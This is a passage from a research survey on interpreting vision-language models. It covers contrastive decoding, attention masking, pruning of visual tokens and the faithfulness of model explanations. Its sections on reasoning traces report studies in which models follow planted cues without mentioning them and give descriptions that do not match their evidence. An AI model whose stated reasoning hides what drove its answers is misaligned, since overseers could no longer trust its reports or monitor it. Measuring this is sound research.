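Contrastive decoding makes the model answer "yes" more often, because the noisy image mostly makes it answer "no" and the method subtracts that tendency. Half of the correct answers are "yes", so this shift improves the accuracy of a model that says "yes" too rarely. On the adversarial questions, the same shift lowered accuracy.

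The constraint matters when the model samples its answers. In one example, the model gave "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Because 8.8% is less than a tenth of 91.2%, the constraint removes "yes" and the model always answers "no", as it would with greedy decoding. On GQA's popular and adversarial questions, the constraint alone gave LLaVA-1.5-7B nearly all of the full method's gain. On the random questions, it gave 1.6 of the 2.8 points.

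Even if a sham method produces the same gain, the real method may work for a different reason. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) therefore measured what the subtraction does to each answer in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. They took the POPE questions to which LLaVA-1.5-7B had answered "yes", wrongly in 257 cases and correctly in 3,453. To repair hallucinations, visual contrastive decoding should push the wrong answers away from "yes", but it pushed 96.5% of them further towards it, by about as much as it pushed the correct ones. The size of the push separated wrong from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.523, barely better than chance.

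They also replaced the subtraction with a constant added to the score of "yes" for all 9,000 questions. The best constant gave 86.9% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding, and beat all three contrastive methods they tested. They chose it by its accuracy on those same questions, which gave it an advantage, but it contains no information about any image.

On captions, where a lower CHAIR$_s$ is better, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 57.4% with sampling, 57.2% with visual contrastive decoding, 53.4% with the constraint alone and 50.0% with greedy decoding. Bendre and colleagues also report that the method raised the scores of 66.5% of the hallucinated objects in its captions. That figure is weaker evidence because it covers only words the model generated, and the model is less likely to generate a word whose score the method has lowered.

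### Whether other contrastive methods do better

The case against visual contrastive decoding is strong, but it only partly applies to related methods. Self-introspective decoding gets its second set of scores by keeping only the least important visual tokens. In tests by Bendre and colleagues, it pushed correct "yes" answers up by 3.11 on average and wrong ones by 1.61. It is therefore somewhat selective, though it still strengthens hallucinations.

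*CONCOR* removes the bias towards "yes" by using 2,000 multiple-choice questions about which object is in a photograph. Chen and colleagues compared the candidates' scores before any constraint had removed options. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, visual contrastive decoding lowered accuracy from 71.1% to 69.2% and increased the right object's lead in only 41.6% of questions. Self-introspective decoding raised accuracy to 81.5%, and AvisC, which alters the visual input according to attention, raised it to 83.1%. AvisC also improved the other three models on these questions.

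These gains may still have little to do with vision. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy with sampled answers, and subtraction can raise the probability of the top-scoring answer without adding any information. Suppose the right object scores 2 and a wrong one 1, and both score 0 in the distorted run. The new scores are 4 and 2, which raises the probability of the right object from 73% to 88%. Greedy decoding would have chosen the right object without the subtraction. Comparing AvisC with greedy decoding on the same questions would show how much of its gain remains.

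### Changing attention during a run

Another group of repairs starts from the finding that models often attend to the right region but still answer wrongly. In the VELens study, raising attention to an object's patches corrected some errors, but a person had to mark the object first. In *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow*, Liu, Choi and colleagues (2026) choose the patches automatically and block text tokens from attending to the rest. Visual tokens can still attend to one another, so information from a blocked patch may reach the text tokens through unblocked patches.

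The method needs one extra decoding step. At each layer, it records the highest attention between each visual token and any text token. It then rescales each token's values to add up to one and computes their entropy across the layers. A token with equal attention at all 32 layers has an entropy of 3.47, while one with its attention split equally between two layers has 0.69. Liu and colleagues block the tokens with the highest entropy first, because they found that relevant patches tend to stand out at particular layers. They try blocking between 10% and 90% of the tokens and keep the setting that changes the overall spread of attention most.

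With LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 50.3% on V\*, a test of small details, and from 55.6% to 60.5% on RealWorldQA, which uses everyday scenes. Blocking the same number of random tokens gave 40.3% and 55.7%, so the choice of tokens matters. But blocking the tokens ranked most important lowered accuracy only to 38.7% and 53.2%. It would probably have fallen further if the answers depended heavily on those tokens.

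Liu and colleagues also estimated the most that masking could improve accuracy. They tried nine masks per question, ranked this time by average attention, and counted a question as correct if any mask produced the right answer. This gave 61.6% on RealWorldQA, 49.9% on TextVQA and 50.3% on CountBench. The automatic method, which doesn't use the correct answers, reached 60.5%, 49.9% and 50.1%. The two sets of masks differ, so the first figures are not a strict upper limit. Still, it is surprising that one attempt does nearly as well as the best of nine, and the result needs replication.

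### Cropping and removing an object's direction

*MLLMs Know Where to Look* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's internal signals to locate the relevant region, then gives the model an enlarged crop of it. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, this raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 55.6% to 56.7% on RealWorldQA and from 85.4% to 87.2% on POPE. They note that cropping makes the model much slower and helps little with counting or relations between objects.

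Cropping, unlike masking, lets the encoder represent an object with more patches, so gains from the two methods mean different things. A lamp 28 pixels wide and high covers four of LLaVA's patches, but it covers 64 in a crop enlarged four times in each dimension. If the model then names the lamp's colour correctly, the original visual tokens may still have lacked that information. The improvement therefore supports the claim that the model can locate the relevant region, but it doesn't show that the model had already encoded the colour. Crops of the same size from elsewhere in the picture would test whether the location matters.

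Jiang and colleagues edit hidden states instead. Their logit lens readings suggested that hallucinated objects have weaker support at the visual tokens than real ones. To remove an object, they take a vector $t$ that represents its name and subtract that direction from the visual tokens' hidden states $h$. In its simplest form, the edit is

$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot t}{t \cdot t}\,t.$$

If $h$ is (3, 4) and $t$ is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4), which has no component in the object's direction. The edit reduced hallucinated objects in COCO captions by up to 25.7%.

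A model's CHAIR score improves whenever the model omits an invented object, for whatever reason, so a text filter that deletes flagged objects from the finished caption would also improve it. An edit supports the claim that the direction caused the hallucination only if it removes the invented object and an equally large edit in another object's direction does not.

### Training models to look where people look

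The finding that models and people attend to different image regions suggested another way to repair models, which is to train them to use the regions that people use. *Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) did this for question answering models by penalising a model during training when gradients ranked the regions differently from human attention. Accuracy rose on VQA-CP, the test in which common answers change between training and testing.

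Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A Negative Case Analysis of Visual Grounding Methods for VQA*, repeated this kind of training with irrelevant regions and found similar gains. They concluded that the extra objective acted as regularisation, keeping the models from fitting their training data too closely. This raises scores on a test that penalises reliance on learned answer frequencies, even if the models use the image no better than before.

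Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, apply a similar idea to models that write out their reasoning. Their heat map adds up what attention carries directly from each patch to the score of an output word, and a second step follows the image's influence through the reasoning to the answer. The reward is the share of the map that falls inside a box people have drawn around the relevant region:

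$$R_{\text{saliency}} = \frac{\text{total score inside the box}}{\text{total score over the whole image}}.$$

If the map's scores add up to 50 and 15 of that is inside the box, the reward is 0.3. The model also earns one point for a correct answer and one for using the required format. For each question, the model generates eight responses, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

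These are averages of the paper's benchmark scores for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, excluding MME because its scale differs. The two approximate rows are based on the differences that Gong and colleagues report.

| Training | Average over nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1% |
| Supervised training on written reasoning | 66.0% |
| Then rewards for answer and format | about 67.1% |
| Then the heat map reward alone | about 68.0% |
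| Then all three rewards | 68.6% |

The heat map reward thus accounts for about 1.5 of the 3.5 points gained. The share of the heat map inside the box rose from 19.3% in the original model to 25.3% after training without this reward and 30.1% after training with it.

These comparisons don't answer the objection from 2020. The ablations in the main text remove rewards or compute the map differently, but none rewards the model for matching an irrelevant or random box. That control matters more because the heat map reward works well alone. This result could mean that looking at the right region is almost enough to produce right answers, or that much of the gain comes from the extra training, regardless of what the box contains.

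Training could also change the map without changing what the model relies on. The map covers only direct contributions, so a model could raise its reward by shifting those while still using other regions indirectly. Gong and colleagues tested the map on Qwen2.5-VL-3B before this training, and it did about as well as or better than older methods on deletion and insertion tests. Repeating these tests on the trained model would show whether the map still marks the regions its answers depend on.

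### Dropping visual tokens to save time

Visual tokens make up most of the input to models such as LLaVA-1.5, and every layer has to process them. Studies of information flow suggest that much of this work is unnecessary once the text tokens have received the necessary information from the image. *Boosting Multimodal Large Language Models with Visual Tokens Withdrawal for Rapid Inference* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested this with LLaVA-1.5-7B on the MME benchmark. The model scored 1,866 points normally, 971 without the image, and 1,872 when all visual tokens were removed after layer 16. With a blank white image in the first 16 layers instead, it scored 845. The model therefore needs the image's visual tokens only in the first half of its layers.

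This helps to explain a striking figure in Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *Lifting the Veil on Visual Information Flow in MLLMs*, who report that image tokens have only 0.03% of the importance of instruction tokens. They first score each connection, from position $j$ to position $i$, by multiplying its attention weight by the gradient of the loss:

$$I(i,j) = \Big|\sum_h A^h_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A^h_{ij}}\Big|.$$

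They then add up the connections from the image tokens and divide by the number of image tokens, and do the same for the instruction tokens. The 0.03% is therefore a ratio of two per-token averages. With 576 image tokens and a 30-token question, the total for the image tokens would be 0.0003 × 576 / 30, or about 0.6%, of the total for the question.

That is still very little, probably because much of the image's influence reaches the answer through the question, as the knockouts by Zhang and colleagues showed. If the final position gets the lamp's colour from the word "light", that connection counts towards the instruction, even though the colour came from the image. Gradients also measure the effect of small changes. If ten patches all carry the colour, slightly weakening the connection to one would hardly matter, but removing all ten would. A model can therefore have a score of 0.03% and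 still lose nearly half its points without the image.

In a more direct test, Yin and colleagues blocked the instruction tokens from attending to the image tokens. Doing this in the first five layers changed the answers a lot, while doing it in the last five had much less effect. Their pruning method, HiMAP, follows this pattern. After layer 2, it keeps the half of the image tokens that the instruction attends to most. After layer 8, it keeps the quarter of the remainder that ranks highest by attention among image tokens. This reduces LLaVA's 576 image tokens to 288 and then 72.

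This reduced the computation to 24% of the original, while accuracy rose from 78.3% to 78.6% on VQA v2 and fell from 86.4% to 86.2% on POPE. For captioning, Yin and colleagues delayed the second cut to layer 15 so that the model could process more of the image. The CIDEr score on the NoCaps benchmark then fell only from 78.8 to 78.7.

The choice of ranking matters most at the first cut, where ranking by attention among image tokens gave 62.4% accuracy on ScienceQA, compared with 68.3% for ranking by the instruction's attention. At the second cut, the two rankings differed by only 1.2 points, which is weaker evidence that image tokens mainly exchange information with each other in deeper layers.

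Unchanged accuracy is good evidence that a model can do without the dropped tokens, but only for the questions tested. Lin and colleagues show a case where an older pruning method discarded important patches showing a bottle and kept unimportant ones showing a cake. Conversations are also a problem for methods that choose tokens based on the question, because a follow-up about another part of the picture may need patches that seemed irrelevant to the first question.

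### Controls for a repair

Researchers should test a repair against a fair baseline. If the original model samples its answers and the repair makes it nearly greedy, the comparison measures the effect of the decoding change. Researchers should report the share of "yes" answers, how many wrong answers the repair corrects, and how many right answers it makes wrong.

The next control is a sham repair, which makes an equally large change without the supposedly important information. The sham can use a constant for a decoding method, a random set of patches for masking, a vector of the same length in another direction for an edited hidden state, or a box in the wrong place for training. It needs as much tuning as the real method. If the sham does equally well, the real method's gain doesn't support the proposed mechanism, although the mechanism may still exist.

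A repair can have several effects at once, so it may outperform the sham for reasons other than the proposed one. To test the proposed cause, researchers can undo it while leaving the rest of the repair in place. Suppose that raising attention to the lamp corrects 100 answers about its colour. If returning only that attention to its original level makes 80 of them wrong again, and doing the same for other patches affects 5, most of the gain depends on attention to the lamp. For a model trained to attend to the right region, covering that region should reduce accuracy more after training than before.

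Pruning needs a different check because it succeeds when it leaves accuracy unchanged. The test must use questions that the model gets wrong without the image, and dropping the same number of random tokens must lower accuracy on them. Otherwise, a method that discards the wrong tokens would also pass.

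## Reasons the model gives for its own answers

Anyone can ask a vision-language model why it gave an answer, even without access to its hidden states or attention weights. The reason may be a sentence written after the answer, a trace of reasoning written before it, or a program that computes the answer. But the model generates the reason too, and models can describe images that nobody supplied, so fluent visual detail doesn't show that a reason is true.

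### Rationales written after the answer

In *Multimodal Explanations*, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) collected VQA-X, a dataset in which people explain why the answer to a question about a photograph is right. They trained a model to answer first and then write an explanation from the image, the question and its own answer. A second attention map marked the region that supported the explanation. For the street photograph, such a model might write "because the top lamp is lit" and mark the lamp.

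Researchers usually score these explanations by how closely they resemble human ones. *The Current and Future Role of Visual Question Answering* (Caro-Martínez, Wijekoon and colleagues, 2023) lists five text metrics for this, including BLEU-4, from machine translation, and CIDEr, from image captioning. For the marked region, it lists rank correlation and the earth mover's distance, which measures how far the weight on one map must move to match the other.

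These scores measure plausibility. The people who wrote the reference explanations knew why an answer was right, but not how a model would arrive at it. If one model uses the lamp in the image and another answers "red" from its language prior, training pushes both towards the same human sentence about the top lamp. Both can score perfectly, although the sentence is true only of the first model. If the second wrote "because lights are usually red", its explanation would be faithful but score badly.

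A better test is to change what the rationale cites. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) did this with 120 image-question pairs. A language model picked a visual feature from each explanation, and an image editor altered it, for example by turning a yellow traffic light green. The tested model then answered and explained again. It passed only if a language model acting as judge found that both the new answer and the new explanation fitted the edit.

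The average score was 0.674 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.559 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.435 for the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The score for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell to 0.555 when Qwen3 replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro in choosing the edits and judging the results. This drop is about as large as its lead over the next best model. The judge also read only the editing instruction and the model's replies, so if the editor had failed to change the light, a model that correctly answered "yellow" again would have failed the test.

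When the edit works, passing the test is evidence that the answer responds to the cited feature, but the rationale may still leave out other things the answer depended on.

### Comparing the inputs behind answer and explanation

Parcalabescu and Frank avoid edits and judges with CC-SHAP, which compares the inputs that drive an answer with those that drive its explanation. They take the Shapley credit $\phi_j^t$ of each input $j$ for every generated token $t$, rescale each token's credits so that their sizes add up to one, and average over the $T$ tokens:

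$$c_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\frac{\phi_j^t}{\sum_i |\phi_i^t|}.$$

This gives one list of credits for the answer and another for the explanation. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose the inputs are the words "colour" and "light", a lamp patch and a car patch. If their credits are (0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0) for the answer and (0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1) for the explanation, the score is 0.51. The word "colour" contributed most to the answer, and the lamp patch contributed most to the explanation.

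In the four models tested, the text's share of the credit was 1 to 30 points lower for explanations than for answers. It fell further when the model reasoned before answering than when it explained its answer afterwards. On multiple-choice questions about captions, three of the models had negative CC-SHAP scores, while the newest, mPLUG-Owl3, had positive ones. Two of those three had positive scores on questions with free-form answers, so the sign of the score depends on the task as well as the model.

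Parcalabescu and Frank ask why a model would use the image little when answering but more when explaining its answer. The model may invent its reasons afterwards. But an explanation also has to name objects and colours that a one-word answer leaves out, so even one that gives the model's real reasons may draw more on the image. They acknowledge that nobody can say how high the score should be and call it a measure of self-consistency, not faithfulness.

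CC-SHAP also does not account for the content of the explanation. A model might answer "red" from the lamp's colour and then write "because the lamp is at the top". The same image patch would drive both the answer and the explanation, so the score would be high even though the stated reason is false.

### A benchmark of altered photographs

Reasoning traces come before the answer, so the answer can depend on them. In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested such traces with pairs of photographs, because a model can't find the differences between two pictures from the question alone. They recoloured, removed or moved objects in COCO photographs, and people checked the results. Of the 3,000 pairs, 2,000 have one difference and 1,000 have two to five.

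For the pairs with one difference, Lv and colleagues asked 12 models whether the pictures were the same and, separately, whether they were different. GPT-4o answered "yes" to both questions for 5.0% of the easy pairs and 22.8% of the hard ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 16.5% of the easy pairs and 37.5% of the hard ones. They conclude that models contradict themselves more when the evidence is harder to see.

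Seven of the nine open models did the reverse. Qwen2.5-VL-7B contradicted itself on 23.0% of easy pairs but only 12.2% of hard ones. It also called 90.1% of hard pairs the same, compared with 76.0% of easy ones. A model that consistently misses the difference rarely contradicts itself, so a low contradiction rate is not evidence of good reasoning.

For the other pairs, Lv and colleagues asked each model how many differences there were, then told it that this number was correct and asked it to describe the differences. GPT-4o checked each description against the true list. The share of correct descriptions, which they call difference reasoning faithfulness, ranged from 23.4% for MiniCPM-V-2.6 to 58.3% for GLM-4.5V. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 40.4% and GPT-4o 39.3%.

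GLM-4.5V scored 92.5% on noticing that something had changed. Lv and colleagues call the gap between such scores and the lower scores for describing the change "seeing but lying", which is too strong. If a model mistakes a moved chair for a missing one and says that the chair is missing, its trace is wrong but may still be faithful. Reporting a change is also weak evidence that the model saw it, since every pair has at least two differences and a model that always reports a change would be right every time.

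They also compared attention maps with token activation maps and identified two kinds of failure. In the first, the model hardly attends to the altered region and guesses. In the second, it attends to the right place but writes something else. In one example, the attention map highlights food that differs between the pictures, but the model writes that the pictures are identical.

Lv and colleagues demonstrate the second failure only with example cases, which don't show how common it is. Attention to the food also doesn't show that the model detected the difference, so the text may faithfully report a perceptual error. Probing for the difference and then patching could distinguish such an error from unfaithful text.

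Lv and colleagues attribute the failures partly to a decline in attention to the image as the trace grows longer. Some decline is harmless if the relevant information has already moved into the text tokens. Their fix, which increases attention to the image among other changes, raised the share of correct descriptions for Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 29.5% to 33.7%.

### Planted hints

Planting a hint gives researchers a known influence on the answer, which SPD-Faith Bench lacks. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) used 100 questions about which of two boxed objects was closer to the camera. They added a cue favouring either the right or the wrong option, and studied cases where the model's answer followed the cue in both versions. Some cues were in the text, such as "According to me, the answer is (B)", and others were in the image, such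 as a written hint or a thicker box around one object.

GPT-4.1 then checked whether each trace named the cue as a reason. Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason named the cue far more often than the others, whose rate was close to zero. These models still named image cues less often than text cues, and they almost never mentioned the thickness of a box or whether an object was on the left or right.

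Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models' explanations mention cues that seem reasonable to use. For every model they tested, the explanations often mentioned using the background to identify a bird as a water bird or a land bird. None mentioned using a person's gender to judge hair colour, although the models' accuracy depended on it.

Some traces showed the influence without naming it. One described a refrigerator as smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. Such reversals are a useful warning sign, but they were less common with image cues, which are also mentioned least often.

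A model can mention a misleading cue and still follow it. *Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 50 scenes of coloured polygons that the model had judged correctly without cues. When marks in the image supported a wrong answer, the model gave that answer 44 times and mentioned the marks in only 4 of those cases. With an added text hint for the same wrong answer, it followed the cues 49 times and mentioned at least one of them in 43 of those cases.

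The traces disclosed more while the answers got worse. The disclosure was also incomplete, since 35 of the 43 mentioned only the text hint. Rahimiakbar and colleagues point out that the model may not have perceived the marks as an endorsement, so it was not necessarily concealing something it had registered when it left them out.

Prompting the model to state its visual evidence and any cues did not help it resist the cues. On 40 of the scenes, the number of wrong answers that followed a cue without mentioning one fell from 6 to 0, but the model still gave the endorsed wrong answer 39 times. Small tests of newer commercial models, which also used only questions the models had answered correctly without cues, gave mixed results.

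| Model | Questions | Followed the misleading cues | Followed them without mentioning any |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | Art style and visual similarity | 19 of 22 | 19 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Polygons | 12 of 34 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Art style and visual similarity | 19 of 21 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Polygons | 15 of 36 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Polygons | 20 of 42 | 0 |

On recoloured photographs, GPT-6 Luna followed the cues in none of 48 questions, and Claude Haiku 5.5 followed them in two of 49. Whether a model leaves a cue unmentioned therefore depends heavily on the model and the task. A reasoning trace with no mention of a cue is weak evidence that no cue was present.

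### Whether the answer depends on the trace

A trace can omit an influence and still contain reasoning that the model needed. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues, 2026) examines when 18 models settle on an answer. It cuts their traces short at each step and measures the probability of every option. The final answer was often already the most probable option before the first step or within the first few.

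On mathematical problems with diagrams, models trained to reason became steadily more accurate as they received more of their own reasoning trace, while the accuracy of instruction-tuned models hardly changed. On science questions, the later steps added little for most models. Some models therefore use the trace to solve some problems. When the answer is settled from the start, the trace may still describe the right evidence, but it didn't produce the answer.

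The influence of a reasoning trace is hard to interpret because the trace can also state the answer. Rahimiakbar and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-7B continue from different opening texts on 50 recoloured photographs with misleading cues. The model got 3 right when it continued from reasoning it had written with the cues present, and 30 when it continued from reasoning it had written without them. It got 38 right when the opening text gave only the answer it had reached without cues, and 1 when the answer was removed from the uncued reasoning.

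So most of the benefit seems to have come from the stated answer. The shortened reasoning consisted mainly of general strategies, and more specific visual observations might have helped more. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (Zhao, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that inserting incorrect reasoning made models tuned with reinforcement learning substantially less robust and less confident. This also shows that models respond to the text of a trace, but they may be copying its conclusion without following its argument.

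### Cropping and zooming

Some models crop and enlarge parts of the picture while they reason, a practice that OpenAI's o3 made popular. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) argues that visible crops show which region an answer is based on. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this claim by secretly replacing each crop a model requested with one of the same shape from elsewhere in the picture. The table gives accuracy on V\*, the test of small details.

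| Model | No cropping | Requested crops | Random crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% |

DeepEyes did equally well with the wrong crops, so its crops don't reliably show what its answers depended on. The collapse of the last two models is harder to interpret. They often detected that the crop was wrong and kept requesting new ones until they reached the limit, which happened in 59.2% of runs for Qwen3-VL-8B and 84.8% for Mini-o3. When Wang and colleagues forced an answer at the limit, accuracy was still well below normal, which suggests that the missing evidence mattered too.

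They also replaced single crops with random ones and measured how far the right option led the strongest wrong one. For DeepEyes, this lead grew by an average of 0.412 after a requested crop and 0.359 after a random one, so the crop's content accounted for only 0.053. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the lead grew by 0.200 and 0.001, so nearly all of the gain came from the content. But in 64% of its requests, the lead was already above 0.95 before the model received the crop, so the crop could at most confirm the answer it already had.

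### Answers computed by programs

A program can make the answer depend on its visible steps by construction. For the question "Is the mug left of the laptop?", it might read:

```
mug = find("mug")
laptop = find("laptop")
answer = "yes" if mug.x < laptop.x else "no"
```

If `find` places the mug's centre 140 pixels from the left edge and the laptop's centre 310 pixels from it, the answer is "yes". A reader can mark both positions on the photograph and repeat the comparison.

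Neural module networks (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2016) were an early version of this idea. They assemble a network for each question from small neural modules. For the example question, one module finds the mug, one finds the laptop and one judges their relation. The modules pass each other maps of the image instead of exact positions, and training adjusts them together based on the final answer. Caro-Martínez and colleagues count systems that work in visible steps as interpretable, even though each step is usually a neural network whose workings people can't interpret.

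Training on the final answer doesn't force a module to do the task it is named for. The mug module could highlight both the mug and the laptop, and the last module could then judge their arrangement. The answer would be right, but the map labelled "mug" would be misleading.

Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) found this problem in practice in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*. They compared the modules' outputs with what people would expect from the modules' names, and found that the two could differ even when the final answer was correct. Three changes helped for statements about photographs. They first trained the modules that find objects on labelled examples. They replaced a flexible counting module, which could make up for poor maps, with one that simply adds up probabilities. They also gave each module the vectors of its own words without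 context from the rest of the sentence, because that context could reveal the whole task. The modules then behaved much more as their names suggest, with little loss of accuracy.

ViperGPT (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) avoids joint training. A language model writes a Python program much like the one above, and the program calls existing vision models. Because the detector is trained separately, it can't learn a private code with the other steps. It can still mistake a vase for the mug, and the program may not match the question's meaning, for instance if "left" means the left of a person facing the camera. The program can also pass a question to a vision-language model. If it passes on the whole question about the mug and the laptop, the program doesn't show how that model reached its answer.

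Newer systems run code within the reasoning trace. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* lists Thyme, CodeV, PyVision-RL and DeepEyesV2 among the models that go beyond cropping tools to run code. In Thyme, the code produces a new view of the picture, which the model takes as input before writing the answer itself. This is more flexible than ViperGPT's approach, but the answer is no longer guaranteed to follow from the code's result.

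In Wang and colleagues' tests, replacing Thyme's crops with random ones changed its accuracy by no more than 1.1 points on any of five benchmarks. Thyme was still more accurate with random crops than without tools, so the content of the crops can't explain most of that advantage. But the accuracy figures alone don't show how many questions involved a crop. If few did, the crops might still have mattered for those questions.

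### What a reader can infer from each

The three forms support different conclusions about the same "yes" to the question about the mug.

| Stated reason | What a reader can infer | What needs a test |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale after the answer | The model can produce this justification | Whether the cited evidence affected the answer |
| Reasoning trace | The model could read this text when it answered | Whether it used the text, and what else influenced it |
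| Program that returns the answer | The answer follows from the intermediate results | Whether each step did what its name says |

Suppose the rationale is "because the mug is beside the keyboard, on the left". A reader can check this against the photograph, but has to move the mug to learn whether the answer depends on its position. If the same sentence appears in a trace, the reader also needs to change the sentence while keeping the photograph the same. With the program, the reader can check the two positions directly. If both are right and the code fits the question, the only thing left unexplained is how the detector recognised the mug. If a model takes the program's output and writes the answer, the reader should treat the program as part of a trace, because the answer may not depend on it.

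## Captioning and question answering used to explain other models

Rationales and reasoning traces describe the model that writes them, but researchers also use captioning and question answering systems to describe other networks, such as a classifier that outputs only the name of a bird. The question is then whether the generated text accurately describes the other network.

| | Interpreting a captioning or answering model | Using one to explain another model |
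|---|---|---|
| What researchers explain | How the model reached its own caption or answer | A decision, neuron or hidden state of the other model |
| What the text refers to | The photograph | What the other model responds to or represents |
| What counts as an error in the text | The photograph doesn't support it | The other model doesn't work as described, even if the text fits the photograph |
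| How researchers test it | Change the photograph or hidden states and watch the text | Change the other model and watch the text, or use the text to predict the other model's responses |

### Sentences that justify a label

Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, built an early system of this kind for 200 species of North American birds. It received 8,192 image features from a species classifier, along with a species label, and wrote a sentence to follow "because". For a Kentucky warbler, it mentioned a black cheek patch and a black crown. (Two years later, VQA-X applied the idea to a model's own answers.)

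The training sentences came from people who had described the birds without explaining any classification. For an image $I$, a species $C$ and the words $w$ of a human sentence, training in effect minimises

$$-\sum_t \log p(w_{t+1} \mid w_{0:t}, I, C) \;-\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde w}\big[p(C \mid \tilde w)\big].$$

The first term rewards sentences that resemble the human ones. In the second, $\tilde w$ is a sentence the system has generated, and a separate text classifier estimates the probability of the right species from that sentence alone. If the text classifier assigns the bronzed cowbird a probability of 0.05 for "a black bird" and 0.40 for "a black bird with a red eye", training favours the longer phrase. Neither term compares the sentence with what the bird classifier relied on.

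The evaluation doesn't either. On CIDEr, which measures similarity to human-written sentences, the system scored 56.7, compared with 42.0 for an ordinary captioner using the same features. Two experienced bird-watchers also ranked the sentences of five systems for 91 photographs. The full system had the best average rank, 2.78 (random ordering would average 3). A system that saw only the species name, and so wrote the same sentence for every photograph of a species, came second with 2.92.

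Hendricks and colleagues call their generated sentences justifications, which relate a label to visible evidence, and distinguish them from introspection, which explains how a model arrived at its output. Readers may mistake a justification for an introspective explanation. Suppose a classifier identifies the species of a bird on a lake shore, and the generated sentence mentions a "red head, pointed bill". Both features are visible, but if nearly all training photographs of that species showed water, the classifier may have relied on the lake. If so, the sentence describes the bird correctly but is wrong as an explanation of the classifier's decision, and examining the photograph won't reveal the error.

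The label can also add details to the generated sentence that are not in the photograph. When Hendricks and colleagues gave the model a photograph of a cliff swallow with the label "painted bunting", the sentence included colours that the bird did not have.

### Keeping the image and changing the classifier

One test for introspection uses two classifiers that give the same bird photograph the same label for different reasons, one relying on the bird's head and the other on the lake. A faithful method must explain them differently. A captioner that receives only the photograph and the label cannot pass, because its input is identical in both cases.

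Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, compared three image classifiers in this way. Their method, TEXTER, finds the six internal features that contributed most to a prediction and generates a picture that activates them strongly. It then uses CLIP to choose the best-fitting phrases from a list of 130. For one photograph of a Bedlington terrier, the phrases for two of the classifiers described texture, such as the silver-grey coat, while those for the third described the sheep-like face and narrow muzzle.

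TEXTER's text therefore changes with the classifier, but nobody knew beforehand what the three classifiers relied on, so the phrases could differ and still be wrong. Some of the variation may also be noise, and retraining one classifier from a different random start would indicate how much. A stricter test randomises the classifier's weights. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites earlier work on methods whose output stays the same after this, which means they explain nothing about the model.

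In a follow-up, *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026), the same team scores each phrase by its effect on the classifier. Let $z$ be the classifier's feature vector for the photograph, $g_c$ the score of class $c$, and $\hat v_t$ the direction of unit length that most increases the match between $z$ and phrase $t$ according to CLIP. The influence of the phrase is

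$$\nabla g_c(z)^{\top}\,\hat v_t.$$

If the gradient is (2, 1), a "red head" direction of (0.6, −0.8) scores 0.4 and a "lake" direction of (0.8, 0.6) scores 2.2. The FaithTrace method would choose "lake" even if both phrases fit the photograph equally well.

In one real case, a classifier mistook a jay for a little blue heron. An older method explained the mistake with the phrase "bird in motion", while FaithTrace gave "wetland habitat". Most training photographs of that heron show wetlands. For the ResNet-50 classifier, FaithTrace's top phrase had a negative influence on the predicted class in 3.6% of cases, compared with 25.4% for TEXTER and 85.5% for a random phrase from the list. However, this comparison strongly favors FaithTrace because it selects its phrases by the same score.

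Another problem arises if the classifier's last step is linear, as in a standard ResNet. The gradient is then the same for every photograph, and the photograph matters only through $\hat v_t$. "Wetland habitat" may therefore describe what the classifier has learned about herons in general rather than what misled it about this jay. Replacing the background of the jay's photograph would show whether the habitat misled the classifier.

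*WeNLEX* (2026) generates text explanations for a chest X-ray classifier's predictions. It turns each explanation back into an image and trains the explanation generator so that the classifier's features and prediction for that image match those for the original X-ray. The explanations target the classifier's own prediction, even when it is wrong. This ties the text to the classifier, but text that merely names the diagnosis might also produce an image that gets the same prediction.

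### Captions for single neurons

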